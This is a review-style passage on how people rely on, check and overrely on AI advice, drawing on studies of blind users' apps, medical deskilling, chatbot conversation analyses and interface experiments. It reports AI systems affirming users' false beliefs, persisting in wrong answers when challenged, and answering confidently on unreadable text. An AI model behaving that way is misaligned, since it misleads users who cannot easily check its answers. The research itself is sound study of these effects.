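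AI labels about people might be harder to unlearn than labels that can be checked by counting. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* reports that an AI's biased estimates of people's emotions shifted viewers' impressions of those people in the direction of the bias, whether positive or negative. If smart glasses described a colleague as irritated, the wearer would have nothing to count to check the label, and might treat the colleague in a way that caused the irritation.

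Using words from Chen and colleagues' whispering assistant in a conversation is much like accepting an autocomplete suggestion in the writing experiments, except that the speaker has said the words to another person and may feel more committed to them. Chen and colleagues asked only factual questions. Repeating their experiment with questions of opinion, and asking people what they thought a week later without the earpiece, would test whether the words had changed anyone's mind and whether the change had lasted.

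## Observations and surveys of people who already rely on machine guidance

The experiments described so far lasted from minutes to a few weeks, and the researchers chose the tasks and usually the errors. Many blind and low-vision people have spent years asking AI to describe what is in front of a camera, often because they need to read a label or a letter. Doctors, drivers and office workers also rely on machines in their daily work. Observing these people shows what they do when the result matters to them. But researchers did not randomly assign them to use AI, so it is harder to tell what the AI changed.

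### How blind people check an AI's description

Blind people mostly get machine guidance from phone apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI. The person takes a photograph, and a model describes it or reads the text in it. Some apps then answer questions about the picture. AI glasses without a display do much the same with a camera on the wearer's face. The main difference is that most people who wear the glasses can check the answer by looking at the scene, which a blind person can't do.

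In 2017, MacLeod and colleagues warned that people who can't detect errors in picture descriptions may trust the descriptions too much. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports that MacLeod's team recommended designing for mistrust, for example by telling users how confident the system is. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people, all but one of them blind, who used picture-description apps daily or weekly.

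The participants had many ways to check things without sight. One shakes cans to tell beans from corn by the sound. Another heard that a package was "possibly ice pop", felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. When Be My AI read out the extension number of an office phone, the phone's owner dialled it and reached the school counsellor, so the number was wrong. People also correct familiar misreadings without thinking, such as "dot corn" for "dot com" at the end of a web address.

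These checks work best when the person already has some idea of the answer. One participant's work document had the date 10/01, meaning 10 January, but Seeing AI read it as a deadline of 1 October. Both dates are plausible, so the answer didn't sound wrong. Participants tended to avoid AI for things that are hard to verify, such as whether a shirt has a stain, and asked a sighted person when a mistake would be serious. This roughly matches the checking rule given earlier, which recommends taking more care when there is more to lose.

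Some participants compared two apps. If one reports a clock and the other a hat, at least one is wrong, and *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes using such disagreements as a warning. Agreement is harder to interpret because users can't easily tell whether the apps' errors are independent. Suppose each of two apps misreads 10% of medicine labels. Both will be wrong on only 1% of labels if their errors are independent, but both could be wrong on nearly 10% if they use the same model, since they may then make the same mistakes.

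People also questioned the AI's answers. The participant who had dialled the wrong extension told Be My AI about the mistake, and it apologised. Another asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was really a white cane, but Be My AI kept calling it a hiking pole. Neither an apology nor a repeated answer reliably shows who is right. The same problem affected the people in the moon-survival task who took their doubts back to the chatbot that had made the error.

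These interviews, like the diaries kept by the two wearers of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, can't show how many errors people missed. The participants were also all regular users, and none had given up on such apps after a bad mistake, so they may be unusually trusting, unusually good at checking, or both.

### Trust that suits one task but not another

A diary study offers a better view of missed errors because the researchers could look at the photographs themselves. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app described each photograph in one sentence and then answered questions about it. Participants used the app 551 times, and after each use they could rate their trust in the result and their satisfaction.

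The first descriptions were very good, and about 92% contained nothing false. The answers to questions were much worse. The table covers the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs.

| Response | All questions (549) | Questions about text and graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or partly correct, with nothing false | 346 (63%) | 64 (41%) |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 (22%) | 54 (35%) |
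| Refusal | 59 (11%) | 28 (18%) |
| Question ignored or technical failure | 22 (4%) | 10 (6%) |

These percentages include questions the app didn't answer. When it did answer, 26% of its responses contained something false, and 46% did for text and graphics. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg or a wrong cooking time.

Participants nevertheless rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries (6%). The low ratings typically came from people who had discovered an error almost immediately. For one participant, the app reported no blue mould on a piece of cheese, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. Another tried to turn down a car stereo and found that the button wasn't where the app had indicated.

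An average rating of 3.76 isn't necessarily too high, because each rating covered the whole exchange, including a first description that was usually right. But participants may have extended their justified trust in the descriptions to the answers, which Lee and See would call low functional specificity. The app didn't indicate that reading a pill bottle was harder than describing a room. When text was unreadable, it still tried to answer and sounded confident.

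One participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers because they had repeatedly been accurate. This is a single case from an interview, but it matches experiments in which people monitored cues and automated aids less closely when these were usually right. The researchers' earlier diary study is also consistent with this. Its participants used an older captioning model that made more errors, and they trusted it less, at 2.43 on a four-point scale compared with the equivalent of 3.07 for the newer app. Well-calibrated users should trust a system more when it improves, so the rise in trust is not by itself a sign of overreliance.

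These error rates are for a model from August 2024 and shouldn't be applied to the glasses that went on sale in late 2026. All the participants were experienced users, who probably caught more errors than beginners would. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be just as hard to notice.

### Blaming the camera

When an app makes a mistake, a blind user often can't tell whether the model failed or the photograph was bad. One of Alharbi's participants wondered whether the inaccuracy was "more my picture taking skills". *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes this as a self-blame bias. Its participants adjusted their trust sensibly to the stakes, and one would not fully trust AI about medicine. But when a minor task went wrong, they often blamed their own aim or the lighting.

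Sometimes they will have been right, because models do badly with blurred pictures. But people who always blame themselves won't learn how often the model is wrong, even when they notice every error. Simulations of overreliance leave this out if they assume that people learn the truth whenever they check. The same could happen to people who wear glasses with a camera, since they can't see the camera's image either. The wearers of Ray-Ban Meta glasses described earlier often didn't discover that an image was blurred until they read the logs.

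*NavSight in the Wild* (2026) describes how people with low vision used a phone app that highlights selected objects on the camera image to help them find their way outdoors. All the participants noticed errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see themselves. One also used common sense, reasoning that the highlight on a pavement should be a continuous line, not scattered pieces. They may have missed other errors, presumably in the parts of the scene they saw least well, where they needed the app most.

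Five participants developed theories about the errors. One found the app accurate when she held the phone still but saw the highlights flicker when she walked, and she started holding the phone upright. Two thought the app worked better with fewer kinds of object selected, so they switched some off. Inconsistent highlights also reduced people's trust. This supports the earlier suggestion that users can tell a real model is unreliable when its arrow jumps, a sign they don't get from a steady, scripted arrow. Smoothing out the flicker without making the model more accurate would remove that sign.

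### What people gain, and what to compare it with

Measuring only errors would give a misleading picture of these tools. In the diary study, a Paralympic athlete used the app to monitor her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. A man preparing to move house used it to find things in labelled and unlabelled boxes. A potter asked how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person. Another participant asked about the buttons above his seat on a plane. The answer was inaccurate but still helped him start to make sense of them, and he thought access to this kind of information could be "really life-changing".

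Privacy is part of this independence. The app read one participant a letter with details of his salary, which he would otherwise have had to show to someone. It refused to read similar information on another participant's envelope. Such a refusal prevents overreliance, but it also sends the person back to a sighted helper with the documents they may least want to share.

Whether an error rate is acceptable therefore depends on what the person would otherwise do. A partly wrong answer about the plane's buttons may be an improvement for someone who would have had no information, while someone who would have asked a friend about the cheese is worse off with the app's answer. The formula given earlier for the overall effect of advice covers both cases, provided that benefit and harm are measured against the person's real alternative rather than perfect sight.

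Evidence from wearable devices is thinner. *Sighted by Default* (2025) reports that nine of 15 participants welcomed hands-free wearables, though they cared more about how intelligent the AI was than about the device. They wanted it to admit uncertainty. One complained that an assistant filled in the parts of a scene it couldn't see with material from the internet without saying so. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a test of an assistant called LifeInsight, in which 13 blind and low-vision people each tried six everyday scenarios and succeeded in 63 of 78 attempts (81%). The 15 failures matter more for judging reliance, because a person who doesn't realize that an attempt has failed may act on the result instead of asking someone for help.

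*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging assistive glasses by whether they increase independence without adding new burdens. Checking the AI's answers is one such burden, so a blind person who has to shake every can and phone every extension to confirm them gains less from the AI than its accuracy suggests.

Sighted wearers can check many answers at a glance, but they are not much better placed than a blind person to check the translation of a foreign sign or the identification of an unfamiliar mushroom. They also have less practice. Alharbi's participants had learned to treat the apps as fallible, and advised beginners to test them first on things that didn't matter. Someone who buys AI glasses for convenience may never test them this way.

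### Doctors working without the AI again

People who can do a task without AI may lose the ability if they stop practising. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) distinguish deskilling, the decline of a skill someone already has, from upskilling inhibition, the loss of chances to acquire one, which mainly affects trainees. An experienced birdwatcher who comes to depend on labels in a lens risks deskilling, while a beginner who has always used the labels risks upskilling inhibition. A test for decline would miss the beginner's problem because the beginner never had the skill.

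Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of the first problem in 2025. Endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, found growths less often when working without AI after their clinics introduced it than they had before. The study is particularly relevant because software that marks a suspicious spot on live video is very similar to a cue in a lens. It also observed professionals doing their real work, whereas the people who went on making the AI's mistakes in the tissue experiments were judging an invented disease.

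A before-and-after comparison is weak because other things can change at the same time. The patients in the second period might have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors might have had more examinations to do each day. Researchers can adjust for measured differences, such as the patients' ages, but not for unmeasured ones. A stronger design would also follow clinics that never introduced the AI and subtract any change there from the change in the clinics that did. Introducing the AI in randomly chosen clinics first would be better still.

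Even if the AI caused the fall, the reason may be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. Doctors who are used to a marker on the screen may search less carefully without it, although they could still find the growths if they tried. Vicente and Matute considered a similar explanation for their results. The distinction matters because a change of habit might disappear after a few days without the AI, or after a reminder, while a lost skill would need retraining. Retesting the same doctors after a period without AI, or tracking where they look, would help to separate the two.

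The wider literature on deskilling in medicine contains more expressions of concern than measurements of skill loss. Natali and colleagues included 22 papers after searching three databases and following up citations. Six were interview studies about people's attitudes and expectations, and the other 16 were reviews, conceptual analyses, essays and opinion pieces. Interviews can reveal that radiographers worry about losing skills, but not whether they have lost them, which only a test of those skills can show.

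Some papers treat overreliance as the cause of deskilling, because people who always accept the AI's answer get no practice, while others treat it as a consequence, because people who have lost the skill can no longer tell when the AI is wrong. Both could be true, in which case each would make the other worse. Natali and colleagues also point out that AI can teach, as the accurate algorithm did in the experiment with moving dots.

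### Satellite navigation and skills people can do without

Drivers have relied on spoken directions for much longer than anyone has relied on AI glasses. A driver who only follows instructions has little reason to notice landmarks or work out how streets connect, so may remember less of the route. It is harder to establish whether years of this weaken a person's sense of direction, because people who easily get lost have the most reason to use satellite navigation. Heavy users could therefore have worse spatial memory even if it had done them no harm. Comparing the same people over several years helps, but only random assignment would fully remove the problem, and few drivers would agree to give up navigation for years.

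How much such a loss would matter is also debatable. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, argue that someone who gains satellite navigation and loses the ability to steer by the stars is no less able to live by their own values. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make a similar point about calculators and mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They think language models are different because these models are less reliable and affect broader abilities, such as reasoning and writing.

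By this standard, AI glasses would involve both kinds of skill. Losing the ability to remember a walking route would be a narrow loss, and tolerable while the glasses work. It would be more serious for wearers to stop judging for themselves whether a stranger seems angry or a road is safe, partly because they need the same judgement to notice when the glasses are wrong.

### Counting incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, and asked three language models to identify incidents in which people had relied on an AI without adequate checking or supervision. Of 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025, all three models agreed on 147, or 11%. These involved every kind of AI, not only chatbots. In a typical example, lawyers cited six cases in a court brief, unaware that a language model had invented them.

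The 11% could be much too low. One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents by hand without knowing the models' answers. The researcher and the models each found overreliance in 37 of them, but agreed on only 26. In the researcher's opinion, then, the models were right about 70% of the incidents they labelled as overreliance, and missed it in 11 of the other 63. At these rates, the whole database would contain about 103 correctly labelled incidents and about 208 missed ones, or roughly 310 in total (23%). There are more missed incidents than correctly labelled ones because the models had rejected nearly 1,200. This estimate is very rough, since it depends on one person's opinion of 100 cases. Ibrahim and colleagues also write that they chose 50 incidents with the label and 50 without, which doesn't fit the 37 that the models labelled.

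Neither percentage measures how often people rely too much on AI. The database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and journalists are more likely to write about a lawyer who cited invented cases than about a cook who used the wrong oven temperature. It doesn't record the occasions when people used AI without harm, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Harm from ignoring good advice is also much harder to spot than harm from following bad advice. The number of incidents involving overreliance has grown, but the use of AI has grown too.

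Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of widespread harm from overreliance on language models. They attribute this partly to a lack of good ways to measure it, and argue against waiting for proof because some harms, such as deskilling, may take years to appear. That is a reasonable argument for more research, but the lack of measurement doesn't show whether the problem is small or large.

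### When users hand over their judgement

Chatbot companies can look for reliance in far more conversations than any experimenter could arrange. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Software read the conversations and produced summaries, so no researcher saw what individual users had written. It looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead people away from the facts or their own values:

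- The AI could distort their beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that relatives are spying on them.
- They could let the AI make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- They could let it decide or act for them in personal matters, for example by sending a message it had written to someone they love.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software, the largest category.

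The researchers looked for signs of actual harm as well as potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had done things that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent a message written by the AI and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Rates this low are hard to measure precisely. If the software wrongly classified one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% reported. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of people's ratings on a four-level scale, but this test is too coarse to rule out such an error. On the other hand, most people who regret a message probably don't go back to tell the chatbot, so the researchers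 think their figures for actual harm are likely too low.

The mechanism also differs from the one in most laboratory experiments, where the error comes from the AI. In these conversations, the user usually brought the false belief and asked for confirmation, the AI agreed, and the user built on the answer. A low rate of such cases is weak evidence of how often people accept an ordinary factual mistake. Someone who reads a wrong dose from a chatbot and then fills a pill box leaves no sign of it in the conversation.

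In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, but those in which users had acted against their values were not, perhaps because these users had noticed the harm. The high ratings are consistent with experiments in which people felt no less confident after receiving wrong advice. User ratings may therefore be a poor way to judge an assistant on glasses.

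In the same sample, conversations of this kind became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The change in subjects explains only part of the increase, because rates also rose within the highest-risk subjects. But the sample includes only conversations that people chose to rate. As models improve, fewer people may bother to complain about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. People may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

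Some of these users repeatedly asked the AI what they should say next, then sent its words almost unchanged, even though they had time to edit each message. A whispering assistant could supply such lines during a conversation, when the wearer would have only a second or two to decide whether they wanted to say them.

### Checking that leaves no record

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs that users checked Claude's work in 9,830 conversations from a week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something like a document, an app or code. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to explain their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

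One explanation is that people assume work is finished when it looks finished. This would fit the experiments in which people pasted whole paragraphs with the errors still in them. But people can run an app they asked for, and they may check a document in another window or show it to a colleague, none of which would appear in the conversation. Some of the tasks, such as designing a page layout, may also have involved few facts to check. Anthropic mentions all these possibilities but can't tell from its data which are correct.

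The analysis also covered only conversations with several turns, so it missed people who ask one question, copy the answer and leave. They are more likely to be overrelying on the AI than people who stay to discuss the answer. The analysis found that people who refine their requests also question the AI more, but this doesn't show that refining makes them more critical, since careful people may do both.

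### What people can report about their own reliance

Researchers can use surveys to ask about checking that happens outside the chat window. In 2025, Lee and colleagues (not the Lee who wrote *Trust in automation* with See) published a survey of 319 knowledge workers about critical thinking. Unlike logs, a survey like this can show when workers believe they think hard about an AI's output, what prompts them to check it and what stops them.

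A survey that asks workers how much effort they put in can't establish whether their thinking has become worse. A worker who reports less effort may be accepting answers without thought, or may have handed over a dull task that needed little thought. If workers who trust AI more also report less critical thinking, trust may have reduced their effort, or the difference may come from their tasks, because people who use AI for simple jobs have good reason both to trust it and to check it less. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same workers over time or assign tasks at random.

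Other surveys ask workers how often they use AI output without checking it. The answers are easy to misread because they don't show what went unchecked or how many serious errors got through. Suppose two workers each use 200 AI answers a month and leave 50 unchecked. One doesn't check reworded routine emails and lets one serious error through. The other doesn't check figures for clients and lets ten through. Both would truthfully report leaving a quarter of the answers unchecked. Asking whether someone has ever used unchecked output is even less informative, because a person who did so once gives the same answer as one who does it every day.

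People may also answer inaccurately without meaning to. Workers could overestimate how often they check, because they remember catching a mistake better than accepting a routine answer. Those whose employers forbid unchecked use have a reason to hide it. Questions about the AI's influence are the least reliable, because participants in the experiments on dots and on essay writing misjudged or denied its effect on them. Asking about a specific act, such as whether the person opened the source, is safer. Even then, the wearers who looked at the correct manual and still followed the assistant's wrong instructions could have truthfully reported that they had checked.

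The diary study of blind users suggests a better method. Participants usually rated each exchange soon after it ended, and the researchers kept the photograph and the answers and judged the accuracy themselves. Researchers could study office workers or people who wear AI glasses in the same way, and also ask whether and how they had checked each answer. They could then count how many wrong answers people accepted unchecked, how many they checked and still accepted, and how many they caught, without planting any errors.

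## Trials of what an assistant shows with its advice

Researchers have tested assistants that give an answer alone and assistants that add reasons, links or a statement of confidence. They have also tested friendly and neutral tones, and assistants that can decline to answer. Most of these tests involved people using ordinary screens. A good design would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

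### Accepting less and choosing better

Changing what an assistant shows with its advice can make people accept more or less of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, or it can help them tell right advice from wrong. Psychologists call this ability discrimination. A simple measure of it is the percentage of right advice that people accept minus the percentage of wrong advice that they accept. Someone who accepts everything scores zero, and someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong scores 100 points.

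Overreliance can fall without any gain in discrimination, the gap between how often users accept right and wrong recommendations. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 decisions, each between two options, and its users accept 72 of the 80 right recommendations (90%) and 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70%). They make 78 correct decisions. A disclaimer then makes them more suspicious of all the recommendations, and they accept 64 right ones (80%) and 12 wrong ones (60%). Overreliance has fallen by 10 points, but discrimination is still 20 points, and the users now make only 72 correct decisions.

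Bo and colleagues found that several designs for language models reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. Their participants made numerical estimates and worked on problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The designs included a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied an answer without stating it, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people notice and check AI errors. People who reject more wrong advice but do no better overall presumably also reject more correct advice.

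### Two verdicts on the same car

Conversely, people can do better only because they accept more advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs and technical details of each car, along with advice from GPT-5.1 that was multi-modal, meaning it drew on more than one kind of input. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the AI was right on 12 of the 16 cars each person judged.

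One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second also saw the AI's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
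| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by the last column, which rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But people hardly got better at telling right advice from wrong. Those with the fullest display accepted the AI's advice about 10 percentage points more often when it was right and 8 points more often when it was wrong. This still produced more correct decisions because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

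These participants did benefit from following the AI more. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have been right on 75% of the cars, which is better than any of the four groups did. When participants overruled the AI, they were wrong more than twice as often as they were right. The same display could harm someone with better judgement. A car dealer, for example, might reject 5 of the AI's 75 right verdicts and 20 of its 25 wrong ones. If a more persuasive display led the dealer to accept a fifth of the verdicts in each of those groups instead, the dealer would gain one correct decision and lose four.

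When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised people's acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Showing them made almost no difference when they conflicted, although the researchers had expected a visible conflict to make people more cautious.

The AI was no more likely to be right when its two verdicts agreed, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time either way. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so the same mistake could affect both.

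This design shows that people treat agreement as proof even when it proves nothing. It can't show that information about conflicts is useless, because the researchers had removed any link between conflict and error. In a real system, conflicting verdicts might well be wrong more often, and users might learn this by being told or by finding out which answers were right, but participants in this experiment had neither opportunity. The gain from separate verdicts could have been due to chance, while the gain from explanations just passed the researchers' planned test.

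### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* and found that they had different effects. In their experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both.

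| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first two rows are negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Most people's first guess was therefore wrong, and Theta's wrong answers often agreed with it.

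Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report this difference as significant. Sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones, and this contrast was significant.

People clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, but those clicks could still be enough to explain the result. When there was no explanation, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, and people clicked on a source in 28% of those cases. If only the people who clicked changed their answers, about one click in three would have had to change someone's mind. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it.

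However, the sources were unusually good. The researchers found that all the pages were real and relevant and, as far as they could check, mostly accurate, whereas commercial systems sometimes cite pages that don't support their answers. Some participants also said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources, so links that nobody opens, or that lead to poor pages, might persuade people the same way explanations do.

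Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without helping people judge it. This fits the checking rule given earlier and explains why easy-to-check explanations helped in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. A paragraph about water in the lungs is hard to check without knowing the facts.

Sometimes an explanation reveals that the answer is wrong. According to one of Theta's explanations, more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the same explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and people agreed with those answers less often. But the contradictions arose by chance in ChatGPT's text, so the consistent and inconsistent explanations were also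 for different questions. Designers can't count on a model to contradict itself whenever it is wrong, but they could use software to find contradictions and point them out, as the researchers suggest.

Which design gives the most correct answers depends on how accurate the AI is. With Theta right half the time, people with sources alone were correct on about 53% of questions and people with explanations alone on 48%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct on 72% with explanations and 69% with sources. The two designs would do equally well if the AI was right about 75% of the time. A persuasive design can therefore beat an informative one on average accuracy if the AI is good enough. But people with explanations would still accept more of the AI's mistakes, about 8 in every 100 answers compared with 7 for people with sources, and for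 questions about medicine doses that may matter more than average accuracy.

### Evidence on the same screen

Many more people look at evidence when they don't have to follow a link to reach it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Each verdict came with a certainty score and two pieces of evidence that opened in the same window. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third no explanation. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

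Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Discrimination, the gap between these rates, was about 38 points overall and nearly the same in all three groups (39, 37 and 37 points). Almost two thirds of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and they most often named evidence as a basis for their decisions.

This result looks much better than the one for used cars, but the two experiments aren't comparable. People who doubted the fact-checker could ask for more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite verdict, as people who doubted a price verdict had to do. Everyone in the fact-checking experiment also had access to the evidence, so it doesn't show how people would have done without it. The safest conclusion is that people use evidence when it is one click away and they have up to five minutes to read it.

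People sometimes relied on explanations instead of reading all the evidence. The group without explanations opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. This didn't significantly increase the use of wrong verdicts, perhaps because people went back to the evidence when an explanation seemed flawed.

Participants also judged the evidence by its appearance. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to consider them all reasonably reliable. Some still tried to guess where the text came from, and one said that numbers "from respectable sources" had been persuasive. Displayed evidence could mislead people if it merely looks scientific.

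### Saying how sure the system is

A system that reports low certainty on its wrong answers should help people reject them. Warren's participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 47% of those with low scores. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones. The score therefore changed how much advice people accepted without helping them choose which advice to accept, much like the agreement between verdicts in the used-car experiment.

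A certainty score that better matched how often the verdicts were right could help, though perhaps not by much. Suppose half of the verdicts are scored as high certainty and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are scored as low certainty and are right 60% of the time. If people responded only to the score, and as strongly as these participants did, they would use 56% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones. Their discrimination between right and wrong verdicts would be about 6 points better than if they ignored the score.

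The wording of a score can also confuse people. The AI judged the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty", which sounds less reliable than guessing, since a guess between true and false would be right half the time. The number came from a technical measure of the model's uncertainty and wasn't the probability of a correct verdict. Explaining the uncertainty in words didn't clearly help. These explanations listed passages in the evidence that supported or contradicted the claim, and some participants found them contradictory. The group that saw them used slightly fewer right verdicts and slightly fewer wrong ones than the other groups, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

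General warnings are the least specific statement of uncertainty. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice, and bias warnings also failed with the essay writers described earlier. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, since Cabrera and colleagues found that they improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. This would be expected if people need information that differs from case to case to distinguish good advice from bad. A warning that applies to every answer gives them no reason to doubt one more than another, whereas knowing that a system often misreads small print helps them choose which answers to check.

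### Declining to answer

An AI that declines to answer questions it would get wrong leaves users with fewer wrong answers to catch. Suppose an AI that is right on 75 of 100 questions declines 20 of them, including 15 it would have got wrong. It is then right on 70 of the remaining 80, or about 88%, and a user who accepts every answer accepts 10 wrong ones instead of 25. The user has to answer the other 20 questions without the AI's help.

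Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. They had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For roughly half of them, the AI showed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The others always got advice. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded whether people switched to the option the AI recommended.

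| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| The other 340 | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups, although the fall in the second row, taken alone, could be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, an AI that sometimes declined to give advice seems to have prevented a loss of interest in advice more than it created new enthusiasm. On questions they had first answered wrongly, experts who always got advice became less willing to take it as the session went on, from 57% to 41%, while those whose AI sometimes declined stayed above 60%.

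Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because an expert who gets constant advice has to keep comparing it with their own opinion. Experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes declined to advise, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 points. Another difference between the two AIs may explain some of the rest. Where one declined, the other recommended switching to another good option even when the participant's first choice was just as good, and experts may have tired of these needless corrections. The researchers found no signs that disagreement had put people off, but they had few experts to test this with.

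The experiment shows that acceptance changed, but it can't show whether participants could tell good advice from bad, because all the advice was good. The AI also withheld advice at random, although participants were told that it gave advice when it judged that this would help. Experts who become more willing to listen will benefit if the AI withholds advice in the cases where its advice would be worst, but its mistakes could do more harm if it withholds advice in the wrong cases.

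### A friendly manner

Warmth adds no information about whether an answer is right, so it can at most change how much advice people accept. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. For the others, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and gave the same answers rewritten with emotional words and emojis. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

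Yazan and colleagues report that people agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong, and present this as a form of overreliance. But agreement rose almost as much when it was right. In their statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement in both cases. The effect was significant when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.030) and just short of significant when it was right (p = 0.057), which is no evidence that the two effects differ. If warmth had an effect, it probably made people accept more of the chatbot's advice, whether right or wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly.

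Even that effect is uncertain. The model adjusts for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, but they rated this after seeing its answer, so the chatbot's manner may have influenced their ratings. People also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm (4.8 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.7 for the warm one), so the experiment provides little evidence about a cold assistant.

By contrast, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected its answer much more often, whether it was right or wrong. Checking was also largely a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. A design that makes checking easier may do little for people who never check, unless it puts the evidence where they are already looking.

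### Explanations in a headset

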